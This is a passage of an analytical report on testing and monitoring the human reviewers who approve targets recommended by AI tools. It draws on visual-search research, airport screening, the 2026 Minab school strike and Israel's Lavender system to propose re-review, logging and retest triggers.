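- If they notice the problem and approve anyway, a new screen won't help. The commander needs to find out why people are reluctant to refuse.

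The manual also calls for a way to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a "safer mode". For this tool, a safer mode might show the source passages without a summary or recommendation.

A program office could run a small version of this test with a dozen reviewers while the developers are still changing the screen, when redesign costs least. Such a test could reveal that nearly everyone misses the laundry on the balconies, but it couldn't show that the tool is safe.

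Each retest needs new files and new reviewers, since people remember planted errors and developers may design around them. Testers should also report how many times a tool has been tested. A bad tool with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck each time has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

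## Do test results hold once the system is in use?

Even a tool that passes fairly on its first attempt has passed only under the test's conditions. In the example, reviewers worked for three to six hours, and the model was wrong on about one file in five. Once a command fields the tool, the same people may work long shifts for weeks on files where the model is nearly always right.

### What changes after fielding

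Commanders in a war may reward staff for approving targets, whereas nobody gains anything by approving one in a test. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. He calls the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small". *AI at war in Iran* (RUSI, 2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, who sees commanders under growing pressure to create targets quickly.

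The targets also change. By July, according to O'Connor, the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If a command keeps asking for nominations after its staff have used up the clearest targets, a larger share of the new nominations will probably be doubtful. If the share of invalid targets doubles and people catch the same proportion of them, twice as many invalid targets are approved.

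Accuracy also depends on the conditions in which a system is used. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall but less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. The figures are old and concern computer vision, but they show that accuracy in some conditions can be far below the overall score.

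A vendor can also replace the model overnight. Reviewers who have learned which mistakes one model tends to make will keep looking for them after the Pentagon switches to a model that makes different ones.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

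Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast cancer clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, compared with 12 percent when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

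Reading reports differs from searching pictures, so these percentages won't apply exactly, but even an effect half as large would matter. In the example, the tool reduced invalid approvals from 20 to 13 per 1,000 real files, assuming that reviewers accept 45 percent of the model's wrong recommendations. If they accepted 70 percent once such errors became rare, the total would be 18, and the tool would lose most of its advantage. Unaided staff might also do worse on the real files, because invalid targets are rarer there than in the test.

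In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that when targets are rare, people mainly raise their threshold for reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets changes little. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback temporarily lowered the threshold again. Targeting staff could try something similar by starting each shift with a few old files that contain known errors.

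### What airports do about it

Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat they flagged was fake or that they missed one. The method shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and produces a continuous record of how many fake threats they catch.

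*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) analyzed four months of airport screening records and found that screeners caught fewer fake threats on longer shifts with many bags per minute. On those busy shifts, the decline appeared within the first ten minutes. A three-hour test with a steady flow of files might miss such a decline or hide it in the average.

But the method tests only one step of checkpoint screening. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator had a fake bomb taped to their back, and adding pictures of threats to X-ray images of bags doesn't test whether screeners would find it.

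### Could commands plant errors in live targeting?

Testing reviewers with fake targets is riskier than testing airport screeners with fake guns on an X-ray screen, because a fake target may have real coordinates. Suppose 50 reviewers each see one fake target a day and approve 45 percent of them, and the software that withdraws fake targets fails once in 10,000 times. The software would have to withdraw about 8,200 approved targets a year and would miss 0.8 of them on average. Even if later checks stopped most of these, the test might still kill someone every few years, which is hard to defend.

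Planted errors could also do harm if another analyst copies a false report into a different folder before the testers remove it, or if a reviewer dismisses a real warning as another test.

In a replay, testers plant errors in copies of files from past operations and give them to staff during a normal shift. The system has no connection to weapons, so a missed error cannot lead to a strike. Staff will know this, so some may take less care and others more. Exercises with full crews can show whether an error survives several handoffs, but they are expensive, everyone knows they are being watched, and, like replays, they do not reproduce the pressure of a war.

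Planting an error in live work might be tolerable if the error makes a valid target look invalid, such as a nonexistent clinic next door. A reviewer who misses it would delay a strike rather than cause one. But this would measure how readily staff accept wrong reasons to hold fire, and testers would learn little about how readily they accept wrong reasons to attack. The delay could also leave a real missile launcher in place for another day.

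### Minab: what is established

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 dead, including 120 children. Other counts range from 157 to 175.

The Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation by November 26. The head of Central Command acknowledged in May that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Central Command declined to comment in March when journalists asked whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

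In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that US forces had targeted the building intentionally, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the military site next door. A Reuters story in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes the finding as one of recklessness. The two descriptions are compatible if US forces aimed at the building without properly checking what it was. Shalev adds that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had no American account of what staff knew.

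Press reports that cite officials and other sources, mostly unnamed, go much further:

- Central Command used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry (WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*).
- An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, and nobody updated the entry. This comes from the Los Angeles Times, as retold in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
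- The software for developing targets displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Reports disagree about AI's role in the Iran school strike. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. O'Connor notes that some press accounts blame over-reliance on AI.

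The companies' statements leave it largely unclear what part their software played in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

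The outdated record is the best supported part of the story. It is also possible that no language model affected this strike at all.

### Which test would have caught the outdated record?

The answer depends on which press account is right, and more than one may be.

| Reported failure | Test that could reveal it | Would a reliance test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Enter a correction in one tool and see whether it reaches the target folder | No, because everything the reviewer can open agrees |
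| Reviewers had no older images to compare with new ones | Compare old and new images for a sample of records | No, unless the test file includes both |
| Staff ignored warnings about old data | Give staff files with such warnings at wartime pace and count how many they re-verify | Yes, if testers include the warnings and the pressure |

A fair reliance test has to give reviewers enough evidence to find the error, so it leaves out cases like the one in the first row. There, a careful officer could read every document in the folder, find that the summary matched them all, and approve the school as a target. Albergotti's sources make the same point about the satellite photographs, which showed new walls and a separate entrance that someone without the earlier pictures had little reason to notice.

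Auditing the records themselves would help. Suppose a list has 5,000 targets and 2 percent of the entries are badly out of date. A random sample of 300 would have about a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one outdated entry, so the command would learn that its list had a problem. But any particular school on the list would have only a 6 percent chance of being in the sample. To find the school, staff would have to check every entry above a certain age.

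Software could do much of that checking. The Decoder describes a proposal to automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. That seems right for a model with access to outside sources, but a model that summarized only the database would have repeated the old entry.

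### Lavender: 20 seconds or a low threshold?

Lavender is Israeli software that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli magazine +972, gave the first detailed account of it, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said the army had approved the system for wide use after checking several hundred of its choices by hand and finding that about 90 percent were accurate.

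If those figures are right, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Around 3,700 of the people on it would have been wrongly marked. Checking each person's sex would have caught only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

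Kahn and colleagues think the first reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. Public evidence doesn't show which account is right, since one relies on anonymous officers and the other on a military that hasn't released its records. Both accounts could be partly true, because a commander who accepts a 10 percent error rate has little reason to insist on long reviews.

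The two accounts call for different tests. If reviews took 20 seconds, planting errors would show how few of them reviewers caught. If the main problem was the threshold, reviewers could have applied it perfectly and still approved many wrong targets, so testers would have to find out who chose the threshold and what they knew about its effects. The reported check of several hundred names measured only the software's accuracy, and the result was apparently treated as permission to stop looking closely.

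### What to monitor

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterward. A command that waits for a disaster before checking will check too late, and even then it may be slow. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off its own intelligence review of the Minab school strike.

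Monitoring should start with a log of what each approver saw: the exact summary, the model version, any warnings, the sources available, and the ones the approver opened. Without this log, investigators can't tell whether an approver ignored evidence or never had it.

Acceptance rates are more useful when analysts separate them by file difficulty. Suppose a unit accepts 720 of 800 easy files and 120 of 200 hard ones in March, then 640 of 800 easy files and all 200 hard ones in June. The overall rate is 84 percent in both months, so it doesn't show that acceptance of hard files rose from 60 to 100 percent.

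Blind re-review comes closest to measuring errors. An outside team draws a random sample of decisions and judges the files again without seeing the first decision or the model's summary. If the team finds 4 wrong approvals among 100 approvals, and the unit approved 2,000 targets that month, the best estimate is that 80 were wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 199, so a command needs several months of samples to see a trend. The outside team should also use sources beyond the target database, or it will repeat any errors in the database.

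Near-miss reports cover errors that someone caught before a strike. Civil aviation has collected its own near-miss reports for decades, and US pilots who report to NASA's system get confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Advisory software would probably need a reporting system separate from the one in the Senate's defense bill.

People can game every one of these numbers, often without meaning to deceive anyone.

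| Measure | How people can game it | What makes gaming harder |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | Open each report and close it at once | Ask a few questions about the content |
| Time per decision | Sit through a required 60-second pause, then click | Look for a cluster of approvals just after 60 seconds |
| Rejection rate | Reject a few easy or valid targets as token overrides | Re-review the rejections too |
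| Acceptance of hard files | Label awkward approvals "easy" | Have outsiders grade difficulty before the decision |
| Blind re-review | Choose tidy files for the sample | Let an outside office draw it at random |
| Near-miss reports | Stop reporting, so the unit looks safer | Compare reports with errors that re-review finds |

The last comparison can be simple. If re-review finds 20 errors that staff noticed before any strike, and staff reported only 5 of them, about three quarters of near misses are going unreported. A rise in reports the next month might be good, because it could mean staff are reporting more of the near misses they notice.

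### When to test again

Any change to the model, its instructions, its search tool or its data sources should trigger a check. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's main target database dates from the 1980s and that its automated replacement is years late. Switching to the new system could change every summary that draws on the database, even if the model stays the same.

Testers can first run a fixed set of old files through each new version and compare the results, so they don't need to recruit people every time. Suppose the old model wrongly recommended 20 invalid targets per 1,000 files, 3 of them because it omitted signs of civilians. The new model wrongly recommends 10, but 8 of those involve such omissions. It makes half as many wrong recommendations but is arguably more dangerous, so testers should test it with reviewers before it is released to staff.

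Vendors can game this as well, by training on the saved files or by splitting a large update into ten small ones that each fall below the trigger. Testers should keep some files secret and compare each version with the last one they tested with people, not just with the previous one. Monitoring can also trigger a retest when the software hasn't changed, for instance if re-review finds more wrong approvals two months in a row or the pace of work is faster than in the test.

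### Does the approver just absorb the blame?

Critics argue that institutions like to keep a person in the process because that person can take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

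The argument about Minab already shows some of this. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered intelligence and analyzed images. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who agrees that people failed to update a database but adds that others built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". An inquiry that looked only at the analysts would not address the system's speed.

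Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 directive into law and is meant to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Without that responsibility, there may be no one to hold accountable for a wrongful strike. But Congress can make an officer responsible without giving that officer the time or evidence to exercise that responsibility.

Measuring approvers' authority and workload can help show whether a wrong approval came from carelessness or from the conditions they worked under. If the log shows that an approver received 400 files in an eight-hour shift, or 72 seconds each with no breaks, and that superiors reversed 9 of the approver's last 10 refusals, it would be hard to blame the next wrong approval on one person's carelessness. The evidence would point to whoever set the quota and overturned the refusals.

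The critics could answer that a command will use the same log against the approver, by showing that the approver could have opened the right report with one click. That could easily happen. Commands could limit it by keeping monitoring data out of routine discipline, as aviation does with many pilots' reports, and by recording who set the pace of work as well as who gave the approval. Someone outside the chain of command also needs access to the log, because it won't protect the approver if only the command can read it.
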